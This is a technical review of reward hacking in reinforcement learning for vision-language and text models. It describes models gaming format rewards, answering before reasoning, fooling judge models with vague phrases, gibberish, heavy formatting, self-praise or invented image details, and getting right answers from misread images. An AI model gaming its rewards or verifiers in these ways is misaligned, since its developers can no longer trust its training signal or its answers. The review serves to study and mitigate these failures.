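Even a small difference in reward can make a model collapse into one behavior. In *VisionThink* (2025), a 7-billion-parameter VLM first sees a low-resolution image and can request a sharper one. To discourage unnecessary requests, the researchers deducted 0.1 from correct answers that used the sharper image. The model then collapsed into always answering directly, because it could sometimes guess correctly from the blurry image and avoid the deduction. The deduction caused this collapse, rather than the format reward, but a format reward can backfire in the same way. The researchers fixed the problem by penalizing direct answers instead whenever fewer than a fifth of the correct answers to a question were direct.

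### Correct tags around empty reasoning

A model may keep writing reasoning tags but put very little between them. *Seeing Isn't Enough* (2026) trains two VLMs using a format check, a text pattern that accepts anything between the reasoning tags, including nothing, as long as a box for the final answer follows. For three other VLMs that don't normally write these tags, the check requires only the box, so a boxed answer with no reasoning would earn the full format reward.

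Zhou and colleagues saw generic filler in a 2-billion-parameter VLM, and *Visionary-R1* (Xia, Zang and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar problem in a 3-billion-parameter VLM. Trained with accuracy and format rewards, the model learned to write short, uninformative reasoning. This was often enough for easy training questions, but on harder test questions the model produced incoherent reasoning and wrong answers. The format reward did nothing to prevent this shortcut, but it probably didn't cause it, since the shortcut already earned reward on easy questions. To fix the problem, Xia and colleagues required the model to describe the image before reasoning, and separately rewarded descriptions that contained enough information to answer the question.

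Another option is to reward longer reasoning. *Reflect-R1* (2026), which trains a video model, adds a reasoning-length term to its format reward, on the grounds that very short reasoning often indicates blind guessing. This rules out empty tags, but a model could satisfy it with padding. *SAIL-RL* (2025) instead multiplies the answer reward by a judge model's score for the reasoning, so a right answer after empty reasoning gets nothing from that product. However, it still adds the format reward separately, so the response receives that reward anyway.

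Training on tagged answers can also hurt performance on tasks that don't call for a short answer. *Vero* (2026) trained a VLM on 500,000 examples from five kinds of task, grading only the text inside the answer tags. The model began to answer every query tersely, and its score on captioning and instruction following, which this training left out, fell from 64.8 to 26.8.

### Medical models that answered first

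The clearest descriptions of models working around a required structure come from text-only medical training. In *Med-RLVR*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on about 10,000 multiple-choice exam questions. They used the last reward rule in the table above, which gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for bad formatting.

The model learned the tags quickly and then began to misuse them. Its reasoning became much shorter, and it opened with statements like "The correct answer is C" and explained the choice afterwards. Later in training, it wrote its step-by-step reasoning before the opening tag and put only its conclusion inside. Eventually most of the reasoning moved back between the tags, but some of the hacking remained.

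Because a model writes its response one token at a time, an explanation that comes after the answer can't have helped the model reach it. Zhang and colleagues tried penalizing early answers, but the model learned to phrase them differently. Penalizing wrong answers made the problem worse. Even so, the model did about as well as a supervised fine-tuned version on the same exam and about 8 percentage points better on health questions from another benchmark. The hacking made the explanations less informative, but there is no sign that it ruined the model's accuracy.

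Bin Tarek and Beheshti (2025), in *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards*, tried to stop both behaviours with a text-only reward that subtracts two penalties:

R = 1.0 × correctness − 0.5 × early answer − 0.3 × misplaced text

To detect early answers, a second model measures how similar the reasoning is to phrases such as "the correct answer is". The penalty for misplaced text applies when a response has too many words before the opening reasoning tag. They trained two 3-billion-parameter models and compared them with versions trained without the penalties:

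| Model and test | Hacking rate without penalties | Hacking rate with penalties | Accuracy without penalties | Accuracy with penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, same exam | 23% | 5% | 34% | 40% |
| Qwen2.5, other health questions | 45% | 20% | 19% | 19% |
| Llama 3.2, same exam | 11% | 6% | 41% | 42% |
| Llama 3.2, other health questions | 32% | 36% | 20% | 15% |

The penalties look promising for Qwen but not for Llama, which did worse on both measures on the unfamiliar questions. The experiment was also small, with 1,000 training questions and 200 test questions from each benchmark. A more serious problem is that the same two detectors determine both the penalties and the hacking rate. If a model learned a new way to reveal the answer early, as Zhang and colleagues' model did, the detectors would miss it, and it would be neither penalized nor counted.

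The early-answer detector may also penalize legitimate reasoning. Its list of suspicious phrases includes "We can conclude the answer is", a natural way to end a sound argument. In a separate test of different detection thresholds, early answers made up at most 1% of responses even without the penalties. Almost all of the improvement in that test, from 13% to 2%, came from reducing the text before the opening tag, which a simple word count can detect.

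Fifteen human evaluators preferred the penalized Llama's responses more than five times as often as the original model's. That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the penalties, because the original model had received no medical training. The study is some evidence that a model can learn to keep its reasoning inside the tags, but much weaker evidence that the reasoning contributes to its answers.

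### Small weight, gating, removal or cold start

Keeping a small format reward is the most cautious change, since it still trains the model to use the tags. In the invented example, this is enough to make attempting the question earn more reward than guessing. It works less well on hard questions where every rollout is wrong, because dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards restores the format reward's full influence.

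Gating keeps a model from earning reward for format alone. *VersaVid-R1* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter video model with the task reward multiplied by a format score of 0 or 1, so that neither well-formatted wrong answers nor right answers in the wrong format would be rewarded. The trained model outperformed its starting model on most of the paper's tests, but the paper didn't compare it with a version trained without the gate, so the results don't show how much gating helped.

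A gate should withhold the format reward from wrong answers as well as the accuracy reward from badly formatted ones. *Can Vision-Language Models Reason about AI Edits in Images?* (2026) does only the second, so it still gives a reward of 1 for correct formatting alone. If a correct answer also earned 1, the guess in the example would still earn more than the attempt (1.25 versus 1.12). Even a gate that does both favors guessing if the format is hard enough, which in the example means that fewer than about 42% of attempts are well formatted.

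Removing the format reward has the same effect as gating if the extractor accepts only tagged answers. If the extractor also accepts untagged answers, removal lets the model abandon the format without losing reward. Several VLM experiments suggest that the cost is small when the model already knows the format:

- *TPRU* (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter VLM to understand sequences of images. Without the format reward, its score on the project's own test fell from 75.7% to 74.4%. The loss was larger, at four to five points, on two sets of questions about putting images in order.
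- *STVG-R1* (2026), on locating objects in video, found nearly identical training curves with and without the format reward, because the starting model could already use the tags.
- In *ATLAS* (2026), removal made final answers harder to parse and lowered accuracy on the perception benchmark BLINK by 1.3 points, from 51.3%.

Text-only results give more reason to keep the format reward. In *SSRL* (2025), models had to follow a longer structure of thinking, searching and collecting information, and the format reward improved performance on every benchmark. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) trained models to compare responses. Without the format reward, the models tended to skip the reasoning, and their JudgeBench score fell from 49.7% to 42.9%, though they did slightly better on two other benchmarks. The reward can therefore help most when the format is complicated, but it can also do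 the most damage then, as in FrameThinker. For a model that has to use tools, gating seems a better first choice than a large separate reward.

A cold start, which is supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning, teaches the model the format in advance. If it raised the share of well-formatted attempts in the example from 70% to 95%, an attempt would earn 0.76 on average even with equal weights, well above the 0.625 for a guess. In practice, a cold start hasn't always been enough. He and colleagues first fine-tuned their model on 2,392 examples of correct actions, but the format reward still suppressed those actions. The model in *S1-VL* also stopped using image tools despite a cold start with them.

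A cold start may also reduce general ability. *VisionThink* avoided one because it lowered performance on general image questions. Instead, it tested several prompts to find one that made the untrained model produce valid tool calls often enough for GRPO to reinforce them. Chen and colleagues also skipped the cold start, arguing that imitating written solutions can restrict a model to reasoning patterns that don't suit it.

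## How do models fool the answer extractor and the verifier?

A model may write the answer to the triangle problem as "70", "70°" or "seventy degrees". Any of these can go unrewarded if the answer extractor misses it or the verifier fails to match it with the reference. Such errors are false negatives. Both steps can also produce false positives. Here are some hypothetical failures on the triangle problem:

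| Step | A right answer gets no reward | A wrong answer gets the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction | The extractor picks up 60, an angle mentioned along the way | The response offers both 80 and 70, and the extractor takes 70 |
| Comparison | The verifier treats "70°" and "70" as different | A judge model accepts "an acute angle" |

If the verifier rejects "70°" but accepts "70" from another rollout in the group, the update makes the first rollout's sound reasoning less likely, along with its degree sign. The model can usually avoid this penalty by learning to omit the sign, but the reward creates no similar pressure to abandon a wrong answer that the verifier accepts.

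*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of verifier errors and describes two further causes. The reference answer may be wrong, and a model that can run code may be able to alter the program that grades it. The second matters less for a VLM that only answers questions about images.

### Rules miss right answers, judges accept wrong ones

In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) measured how well three widely used rule-based verifiers grade text-only mathematics. They collected 8,000 responses and had GPT-4o label each one as right or wrong, after checking that its labels agreed closely with human ones. More than 99% of the answers the verifiers accepted were right, but on average the verifiers accepted only about 86% of the right answers, and less than 60% on general science questions. The verifiers can fail to match 0.5π with 90°, or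 "3 hours" with "180 minutes". They also missed more right answers when stronger models wrote the responses, so the problem may grow as models improve.

Many of these errors are easy to fix. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit in which four configurations of common mathematics verifiers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same rewritten answers, all mathematically equivalent to the reference. Spaces and punctuation caused 93% of the failures in one configuration.

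A judge model can handle variations that no rule covers. It reads the reference and the model's answer, often with the question, and judges whether the two answers mean the same thing. But it can accept wrong answers. On MATH-500, a text-only benchmark, Gupta and Joshi report that a rule-based verifier rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language model rejected 16.2% of right answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. In another test, one reward model accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of right ones.

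Irrelevant text can also sway a judge, which is a bigger problem for training. In another text-only study in the survey, researchers replaced answers with single symbols or stock phrases that typically open a solution. Llama-3-70B accepted these 80.6% of the time on average, and GPT-4o 14.6%. A model that learns to output such a phrase can earn the reward without attempting the question.

### A count without a number

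*GLM-4.5V and GLM-4.1V-Thinking* (GLM-V Team, 2025) describes two VLMs, with 9 billion and 106 billion parameters, that developers at Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University trained on tasks ranging from mathematics and charts to video and controlling software. Some of the verifiers in their pilot experiments were judge models. After more than 500 training iterations, a model answered a counting question with "a correct number between 0 and 10" and a relativity question about speed with "a velocity very close to the speed of light". Some judges gave these answers high rewards.

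The extractor worked in both cases, since these phrases were the model's final answers. The comparison failed, probably because the judge treated an answer compatible with the reference as equivalent to it. For example, "a correct number between 0 and 10" is compatible with a reference answer of 7 but not equivalent to it.

The phrase can also earn the reward much more often than a guessed number, because it fits nearly any small count, while a guess of 7 is correct only when the count is 7. If a judge accepts the phrase 90% of the time and the model counts correctly 60% of the time, the phrase earns more on average than counting does, so the reward doesn't encourage the model to use the picture.

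### How weak verifiers hurt other tasks

The GLM-V Team also used good and bad verifiers in the same training run. They had carefully tuned the verifier for STEM (science, technology, engineering and mathematics) questions, but not the verifiers for two other groups of questions, one about single images and one about several images. On the single-image questions, the model changed its outputs in ways that raised the reward without improving accuracy. On the multi-image questions, it learned shortcuts that repeatedly fooled the verifier.

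After step 150, the STEM reward stopped growing, although its verifier was sound. The model's overall score on image benchmarks declined, with sharp drops on MMMU (academic knowledge), MathVista (visual mathematics) and AI2D (science diagrams). The developers concluded that a weak verifier for any one task can make the whole training run collapse.

One network learns all of these tasks, so a behavior that earns reward on one can easily spread to the others. Both weak verifiers were present in the same run, so the experiment can't show how much damage each did. It also doesn't show that every weak verifier is this dangerous.

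*Vero* provides some evidence that the kind of weakness matters. It trained two versions of a 7-billion-parameter VLM, one with ten kinds of reward suited to different tasks and the other with a general mathematics verifier for every task. The average score over 30 benchmarks rose from 52.4 before training to 57.2 with the task-specific rewards, but fell to 51.8 with the mathematics verifier. Most of the difference between the two versions came from captioning and instruction following, where the version trained with the mathematics verifier scored 34.3 and the other scored 70.6. On STEM questions, the two versions scored almost the same, 46.1 and 46.7, and both improved on the initial 41.0.

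A mathematics verifier isn't suited to judging captions, so its errors on those tasks were probably mostly false negatives. The model lost much of its captioning ability as a result but gained little to exploit, whereas the weak verifiers in the GLM experiment rewarded shortcuts. The two projects used different models and data, so the comparison is only suggestive.

### Better markers and a verifier for each task

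The GLM-V Team made several changes to their reward system, starting with how it extracts answers. They had tried using a language model to find the final answer, which lets the model being trained respond in its natural style. This worked for simple questions but was often inaccurate across the full range of image tasks, especially when the answer section was very long or repetitive.

They therefore required the model to put its final answer between two special markers, each a single token added to its vocabulary, and the verifier compared only the text between them. Many earlier projects used LaTeX's `\boxed{}` command, but its braces make it hard to parse when the answer is itself a complicated piece of code, such as an instruction to click on part of a screen. The written solutions for the model's cold start allowed only one marked answer. *Vero* also discourages multiple answers by halving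 the format reward if a response that needs one boxed answer contains several.

Markers prevent the extractor from choosing among several candidate answers, but they don't prevent errors when the verifier compares the extracted answer with the reference. A model can still write "a correct number between 0 and 10" between the markers instead of a specific number such as 7.

The second change was to give each kind of task its own verifier. "43" and "43.0" are the same answer to a mathematics problem, but if the task is to copy the text in an image, "43.0" is a mistake. For text reading, the developers used the edit distance, which is the number of single-character changes needed to turn one string into another:

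reward = 1 − edit distance / length of the longer string

If the image shows "43", two of the four characters in the answer "43.0" are extra, so it earns 1 − 2/4 = 0.5. The same answer would earn the full reward on a math task.

The verifier also makes an exception for years in charts. It allows a small relative error for most numbers, but a tolerance of 1%, which Euclid's Gift used for geometry, would accept any year from 1995 to 2035 when the right answer is 2015.

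For general image questions, the system first looks for an exact match and uses a judge model only if that fails. This saves computation and protects correct answers that the judge might reject. It doesn't stop the counting exploit, because a phrase without a number fails the exact match and goes to the judge. For questions whose answer must be a number, a safer rule is to reject anything that isn't one. Vero uses such a rule for counts and keeps its judge for open-ended responses.

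The developers also recommend unit tests for verifiers, which are small sets of answers with known grades, chosen to resemble what the model produces on each task. Developers revise the verifier until it grades these answers correctly. A test for a counting verifier could include "7", "seven", "7.0" and several vague phrases. Such tests take little effort and should catch known exploits, but a model can still find an exploit that the tests don't cover. The tests may need new examples as training changes the model's answers.

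Good verifiers mattered all the more because the GLM-V Team had also turned multiple-choice questions into open ones.

### A better grader that made a worse reward

A verifier can score better on a fixed test and still become easier to exploit in training. Huang and colleagues found this when they trained a text-only model with 7 billion parameters on mathematics. Their hybrid verifier first graded each answer with rules, then used a judge model to recheck the answers the rules rejected.

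With an off-the-shelf judge of 1.5 billion parameters, the hybrid raised the trained model's average score on six mathematics benchmarks to 57.3%, from 55.0% with the rules alone, but training took about 26% longer. The researchers then fine-tuned the judge to grade answers. On a fixed set of answers that the rules had rejected, the fine-tuned judge accepted 62% of the correct answers, up from 49%, and 73% of the answers it accepted were correct, up from 68%.

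In training, the fine-tuned judge did worse. To check what the training reward missed, the researchers used GPT-4o, a stronger and costlier model, as an oracle judge. It graded responses to 1,000 training questions at each checkpoint. After about 450 iterations, the training reward rose sharply and diverged from GPT-4o's assessment, which later fell steeply as the run collapsed. The model was submitting single characters or long strings of gibberish, and the fine-tuned judge was accepting them. The best checkpoint before the collapse averaged 55.6%, barely better than training with the rules alone.

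The researchers then tested verifiers directly with 13 kinds of meaningless or manipulative answers. Fine-tuning had raised the judge's error rate on one kind, misleading introductions, from 21.7% to 35.0%. Larger judges generally did better, but not always. A 72-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics accepted 12.0% of the bad answers on average, ten times as many as a general model of the same size.

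The original 1.5-billion-parameter judge also failed many of these tests, although the model trained against it never exploited its weaknesses. Huang and colleagues suggest that the model wasn't strong enough to find them. A training run without exploits therefore doesn't prove that a verifier is safe to use with a stronger model.

The most robust verifiers were discriminative ones, which output only a verdict. The vulnerable verifiers wrote out their reasoning first, and a misleading answer could steer that reasoning towards the wrong conclusion. When the researchers trained a model against a 3-billion-parameter discriminative verifier, the reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's assessment throughout training, which did not collapse. The result is promising, but it comes from one run on text-only problems with short answers. Judging whether two descriptions of a photograph agree may be much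 harder without written reasoning.

Later text-only work has confirmed that models can exploit judges, and that whether they do depends partly on chance. Gupta and Joshi describe experiments in which the judge marked answers only as right or wrong, and five of ten otherwise identical runs on mathematics problems collapsed. Most of the responses that the judge wrongly accepted were empty.

### Winning over a judge with style

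Exploits can be harder to spot when the responses still look like answers. *When the Judge Gets Played* (Su, 2026) reports a text-only example from one of 16 training runs, in which a 4-billion-parameter model learned to answer factual questions with headings, bullet points and sections of supposed context. On 150 questions not used in training, GPT-4o judged 31.3% of the model's answers correct, but only 6.7% contained the reference answer.

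Grading the same answers five times gave nearly identical results, so the judge wasn't just inconsistent. Su then had GPT-4o add headings and bullets to the untrained model's answers without changing their content. This raised the share judged correct from 5.3% to 17.3%, so the judge favoured this style before any model had learned to exploit it.

Su replaced the judge's long instructions with a five-line prompt to check only whether the two answers meant the same thing, and didn't see the problem again. The shorter prompt may well have helped, but the exploit was rare to begin with. If it appeared in one run out of 16, there would be about a 36% chance of not seeing it in another 16 runs even if the new prompt made no difference.

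*Vero* reports similar behaviour in a VLM. A text-only language model scored image descriptions and other open-ended responses from 1 to 10. In preliminary runs, the VLM began to praise its own work, claiming that a description was exhaustive or satisfied every requirement. It also invented precise details about screenshots, such as a 15-pixel gap between two boxes or an exact colour code. These details made the descriptions look thorough, and the judge couldn't check them because it couldn't see the screenshots.

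The researchers added a guideline telling the judge to give the lowest score, 1, to any response that evaluated itself. Self-praise then lowered the reward instead of raising it, and they report that this was enough to overcome the hacking. The rule suits self-praise because a judge can recognise it from the text alone. It seems less suited to invented details, since a judge that can't see the image can't tell whether a gap described in the response was measured or made up.

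Shen and colleagues found the same kind of loophole in object detection. The standard score ignored predictions for any category missing from an image's annotations, so a model could list extra objects without penalty. They added a penalty for extra boxes, which raised the model's score on a filtered set of COCO photographs from 11.8 to 21.1.

### When is a noisy verifier harmless?

If a verifier makes mistakes at random, training can tolerate a surprising number of them. The strength of the learning signal depends on how much likelier a right answer is to earn the reward than a wrong one:

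J = 1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate

On the MATH-500 figures above, J is about 0.90 for the rules and 0.50 for the language model. If all their errors were random, the language model would still push training in the right direction, but its signal would be a little over half as strong as that of the rules. GRPO's division by the standard deviation changes the exact size. At J = 0 the reward carries no information about whether an answer is correct, and below zero it favours wrong answers.

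Gupta and Joshi describe a text-only experiment in which researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model still scored 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% when all the rewards were accurate. But a Llama model of similar size collapsed when they reversed only 30% of the rewards, so the formula doesn't guarantee a good result.

Real verifiers also make systematic errors, which depend on what the response contains. A model can learn to avoid or cause these. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, compared the two kinds by training text-only models on sums of decimal numbers, where a program could always determine the right answer. They then added errors to the verifier on purpose:

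| Error added to the verifier | Effect on true accuracy |
|---|---|
| Reverses some rewards at random | Rises more slowly to a similar level |
| Rejects right answers in one common format | Rises more slowly to a similar level |
| Accepts answers that are nearly right | Levels off too low |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | Levels off too low |
| Accepts any response containing "python" | Falls to almost zero |

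When the verifier rejected one format, the models stopped using it and then learned normally. When it accepted near misses, almost every rollout received the reward by about step 50, so the reward did little to make the models more precise.

The two words had such different effects because the model used them in different kinds of response. When it opened with "Certainly", it went on to do the sum as usual. But to use the word "python", it wrote code that it couldn't run and then made up a result. Gupta and Joshi give final accuracies of 64.3% for "Certainly" and 0.6% for "python", compared with 85.6% with an accurate verifier. They add that the damage depended on how much the trigger raised a response's reward and how often the model already used it. The model didn't exploit a trigger that worked only half the time.

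The verifier's error rate at the start of training didn't predict the result. Egashira and colleagues found that accepting near misses on only one side of the right answer could cause a collapse, while accepting them on both sides led only to a plateau, even though the two-sided verifier made more mistakes. This may be because a one-sided tolerance makes it safer to aim slightly to that side than to aim for the exact answer.

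A false positive can also be systematic without being very useful to the model. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained small text-only models to write programs, using either the original tests, about three per task, or a larger set of roughly 100 per task. The original tests consistently accepted some wrong programs, which inflated the training reward by 8.37 percentage points. But on new tasks, the main model trained with the original tests was only 0.20 points worse than the one trained with the larger set.

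The share of rewarded programs that were wrong didn't grow during the 400 training steps, or when Zhang doubled the length of training. The untrained models already produced the same kinds of wrong output, and the errors differed between tasks, so no single trick worked on every task. A phrase that passes for the answer to any counting question is much more dangerous, because a model can use it repeatedly. Keyword checks for whether a response describes the image are risky for the same reason. But Zhang's models had at most 1.5 billion parameters, and larger ones may find more general exploits.

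### Why more reward can mean fewer right answers

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, give a mathematical account of how exploitation grows. They assume that the verifier accepts every right answer but also some wrong ones. If it accepts a share p of all responses, and a share q of those are wrong, the share of responses that are right is:

correct = p(1 − q)

Suppose the verifier accepts 50% of answers at the start of training and 70% at the end, while the share of accepted answers that are wrong rises from 20% to 50%. The reward rises, but the share of answers that are right falls from 40% to 35%. True accuracy falls when the increase in wrong answers among those accepted outweighs the gain from accepting more answers.

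Two effects determine whether q grows. First, wrong answers contribute to the update in proportion to their share of the accepted responses, so an exploit gains strength as it becomes more common. Second, the changes that make right answers more likely than rejected ones also affect the exploit, depending on what the responses have in common. The exploit grows faster if these changes help it more than they help right answers, but its growth can slow or reverse if they help right answers more.

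Moya and colleagues also prove that accepted errors can't, in general, be detected from the training record alone, because the prompts, responses and rewards would look the same if every accepted answer were right. A person who reads "a correct number between 0 and 10" can see the problem immediately, but only because they know what counts as an answer, and the reward doesn't contain that knowledge.

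One remedy is to audit some of the accepted responses and use the results to adjust the training updates. In one test, a text-only model with half a billion parameters had to replace a string of digits according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt included a hint with the right ending but a wrong beginning. After ordinary GRPO training, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to new prompts, but only 2.2% were fully correct. Auditing a quarter of the accepted responses during training raised the correct share to 95.2%.

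The researchers had made the exploit unusually easy by supplying the hint and including examples of the exploit in the model's earlier fine-tuning. The audits were also perfectly accurate, because a program could check every digit. On image questions, a person or a stronger VLM would often have to audit the answers, which would cost more and introduce some mistakes.

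## How often does a right answer rest on a misread image?

Even a perfect extractor and verifier would reward a model that misreads the image, as long as its final answer is right. This can happen in several ways:

- The question's text already contains the facts that the model misread or never looked for.
- The misread detail has no bearing on the answer.
- A second error cancels the misreading, like the slip in subtraction in the triangle problem.
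- The model assumes a typical figure instead of reading the real one, and the real one happens to be typical.
- The misreading leads to an answer that isn't among the options, so the model picks another option and is right.

Lu, Ma and colleagues (2026) give two real examples in *ContextRL*. A VLM counting horses in a photograph missed one on the far left and invented another behind a fence, so it still reached the correct count of four. When asked which of two pairs of magnets had the stronger force between them, the model said the first pair attracted each other, when they repelled. The direction of the force doesn't affect its strength, and the model chose the right option.

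### Answering from an imagined diagram

In *Boosting MLLM Reasoning with Text-Debiased Hint-GRPO*, Huang, Dai and colleagues describe a VLM that based its answer on a diagram other than the one it was given. Points A, B and C lie on a circle with centre O, angle AOB is 110°, and the question asks for angle ACB. If C is on the longer arc between A and B, as in a typical textbook diagram, the answer is half of 110°, or 55°. In this diagram C is on the shorter arc, so the correct answer is 125°, but the model answered 55°.

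That answer would earn no reward in training. But the same habit earns the reward whenever C is in the usual place, and multiple-choice options can rescue it when C isn't. Suppose the options are 35°, 70°, 110° and 125°. A model that calculates 55° won't find it there, and may try 180° − 55° = 125° instead. If two of eight rollouts are right and this is one of them, its tokens get these advantages:

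| Sentence in the rollout | Usual diagram, no options | Unusual diagram, with options | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| "C is on the longer arc." | True, but the model didn't check | False | +1.73 |
| "So angle ACB is half of 110°, or 55°." | True | False | +1.73 |
| "55° isn't an option, so it must be 125°." | Doesn't appear | Right answer, no valid reason | +1.73 |

In both cases the update makes the model more likely to write that C is on the longer arc. Only the unusual diagram without options would discourage this. On the usual diagram the statement is true, so a judge comparing it with the image would find no mistake, and a count of misreadings would not include it.

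Whether the habit of assuming a diagram is typical spreads during training depends on the data. If 90% of the diagrams are typical and the model makes no other mistakes, this assumption earns the reward 90% of the time. Reading the diagram earns more only if the model reads more than 90% of diagrams correctly.

Huang, Dai and colleagues found that their model's test accuracy without the image rose during GRPO training. They suspect that many training questions describe the figure fully in words. Better algebra would also raise accuracy without images, so the rise doesn't prove that the model ignores an image when it has one.

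Their remedy applies only after training. They calculate each token's score with and without the image, then push the score further in the direction the image moved it. This corrected the circle answer but raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average on seven geometry tests only from 37.60% to 38.55%. It also leaves the training reward unchanged, so the model can still get the reward without using the diagram.

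Removing the options from the training questions made a bigger difference. On three geometry tests, the model averaged 40.04% before training and 40.40% after GRPO on the original questions, some of which were multiple-choice. When the researchers converted those to open questions, it averaged 44.59%. They attribute the difference to random guessing, but the options may also have let the model pick the right answer after misreading the image.

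### When the text makes the image unnecessary

Ye and colleagues used their plots of labelled points to test the effect of helpful text directly. They gave each training question a caption from which the model could work out the answer, and kept the images, reward and amount of training the same. The 7-billion-parameter VLM soon earned nearly the maximum reward, as it had without captions.

The model trained with captions was then tested without them on plots more crowded than any in training. Its accuracy at finding the right point and reading the coordinate had risen by 12.0 percentage points, compared with 32.3 after training without captions. Both kinds of training included the images, but the model learned much less from them when it could earn the reward by reading the text.

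### Wrong answers and right answers need separate counts

To measure false reward, researchers need to know how many right answers contain a misreading. They often report instead that misperception causes most of a VLM's mistakes, but wrong answers earn no accuracy reward. *Credit Where It is Due* (2026), for instance, reports that 70 to 80% of failures on the benchmark VisualToolBench were traced to visual perception. HopChain's annotators also found misperception to be the largest category of error.

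The two shares can be very different. Suppose, as an invented example, that a model misreads 40% of images and is right 90% of the time when it reads the image correctly. The result then depends on how often a misreading still leads to the right answer:

| Chance that a misreading still leads to the right answer | Share of wrong answers with a misreading | Share of right answers with a misreading |
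|---|---|---|
| 5% | 86% | 4% |
| 60% | 73% | 31% |

Adding multiple-choice options with weak distractors could move a data set from the first row towards the second. Misperception would then account for a smaller share of the mistakes, which might look like progress, but far more of the reward would go to answers based on misread images.

### Counting false positives in 230,000 rollouts

Lu and colleagues counted false positives in an actual training run. They trained an 8-billion-parameter VLM on about 29,000 questions, roughly half of them visual mathematics and the rest general questions about images. A 32-billion-parameter VLM judged the rollouts. It received the image, the final answer and a full reference solution against which it could compare each step.

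The judge first checks whether the reasoning agrees with the final answer. It then looks for contradictions with the image and for faulty logic, and checks the answer itself. A rollout must pass every check to earn the reward. If all eight rollouts for a question fail, the judge describes their mistakes and the model tries again.

In one pass through the data, the model produced about 230,000 first attempts, and the judge rejected 51.12% of them. Lu and colleagues identified 20,600 of the rejected attempts, or 8.9% of all first attempts, as false positives, with a right answer but flawed reasoning. Each of these also failed a second review by a 235-billion-parameter VLM.

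Their share of the right answers is larger. The judge accepted about 112,000 rollouts, so the share is:

20,600 / (112,000 + 20,600) ≈ 15.5%

An ordinary answer check would have rewarded all 20,600, so about 15% of its rewards would have been false. The 20,600 include errors in logic as well as misread images, and the count doesn't separate the two. The questions were also harder than average, because the researchers had dropped any that the model answered correctly four times out of four.

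Lu and colleagues describe the result as significant reward hacking. The count shows that false reward was common, but not that training made it more common, because there is no matching count from before training.

### How far can the judge be trusted?

The researchers themselves inspected 1,000 of the rollouts that the judge had flagged as false positives and confirmed errors in 95.8%, so few of these flags were wrong. They didn't check the rollouts that the judge had accepted, so this inspection can't show how many false positives it missed.

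Another experiment suggests that it missed quite a few. Lu and colleagues gave 30,000 of the false positives back to the two judges with different amounts of reference material. The judges flagged these shares:

| Judge | No reference | Final answer only | Full solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 billion parameters | 46.25% | 50.03% | 81.98% |
| 235 billion parameters | 51.25% | 54.60% | 82.12% |

Giving the judge the full solution helped far more than using a larger judge. The comparison is somewhat biased towards the full solution, because the smaller judge had used full solutions to find these examples. Even so, both judges now missed 18% of the rollouts they had previously rejected.

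As a rough guide, if each judge catches 82% of false positives and their misses are unrelated, requiring both to reject a rollout would catch only about 67% of them, and their true share of right answers would be a little over 20%. Another weakness is that the 32-billion-parameter judge wrote the reference solutions, so if it misread an image then, it could easily make the same mistake when grading.

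Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) tried to measure perception more directly in *Vision-SR1*. Their model describes the image before it reasons. Gemini 2.5 Flash then tries to answer the question from the description alone. If Gemini fails but their model's answer was right, they count the response as a "language shortcut".

These shortcuts made up 11.5% of the 7-billion-parameter model's responses on MathVerse. The model was right 54.5% of the time, which implies that about 21% of its right answers were shortcuts. The same calculation gives about 30% on MATH-Vision, a set of competition problems, and 10% on HallusionBench, which tests for visual hallucinations.

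A model that writes an inadequate description may still have read the image correctly. It can look at the image while it reasons, so it may use a detail it left out of the description. Gemini may also fail to solve the problem from a good description, or solve it from the question's text despite a bad one.

*Bad Seeing or Bad Thinking?* (2026) compared a similar check with the majority vote of three human annotators on 979 descriptions. The 14-billion-parameter checking model wrongly rejected sufficient descriptions in 9.19% of cases and wrongly accepted insufficient ones in 4.49%. Gemini may well do better, but errors of this size could account for much of an 11.5% shortcut rate.

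Models that grade each step of a solution can also miss misreadings. *TIM-PRM* (2025) examined failures of such graders and found that 35.1% were perception errors the grader hadn't flagged. None of these studies reports a human-checked rate of misreading among right answers in visual mathematics.

### Does removing false positives help?

Lu and colleagues repeated their training with a judge that was given only the final answer instead of the full solution. The trained model averaged 64.71% over eight benchmarks, compared with 66.67% when the judge was given the full solution. Its score was 6.3 points lower on We-Math, a visual mathematics test, but 1.2 points higher on DynaMath, another such test.

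The judge's descriptions of mistakes may also have been worse without the solution, which could explain part of the loss. That part was probably small, since removing the descriptions altogether lowered the average by only 0.3 points.

The researchers also fine-tuned the model on 50,000 of its own solutions, varying the share of false positives from zero to 30%. Accuracy at 30% was lower than at zero on MathVista (77.0%, down from 78.6%) and We-Math (61.3%, down from 63.1%). It hardly changed on HRBench8K, which tests perception of high-resolution images. The harm is modest, but fine-tuning only teaches the model to imitate flawed solutions. Reinforcement learning could do more damage by making rewarded flaws more common.

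### What reinforcement learning does to perception

In *What MLLMs Learn about When they Learn about Multimodal Reasoning*, Chung, Joshi and colleagues (2025) mostly found that training made models better at reading images, although false reward on this scale might be expected to make them worse. Their benchmark, MathLens, uses 926 geometry problems to test perception and reasoning separately. Each problem has a newly drawn diagram, a version with a complete written description in place of the diagram, and short questions about single facts in the diagram, such as which angle measures 50°. The main question leaves out any facts that the diagram shows, so the model can't get them from the text.

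These parts help locate the cause of a wrong answer. If a model answers the short questions correctly and solves the version in words, but fails with the diagram, it has trouble combining perception and reasoning.

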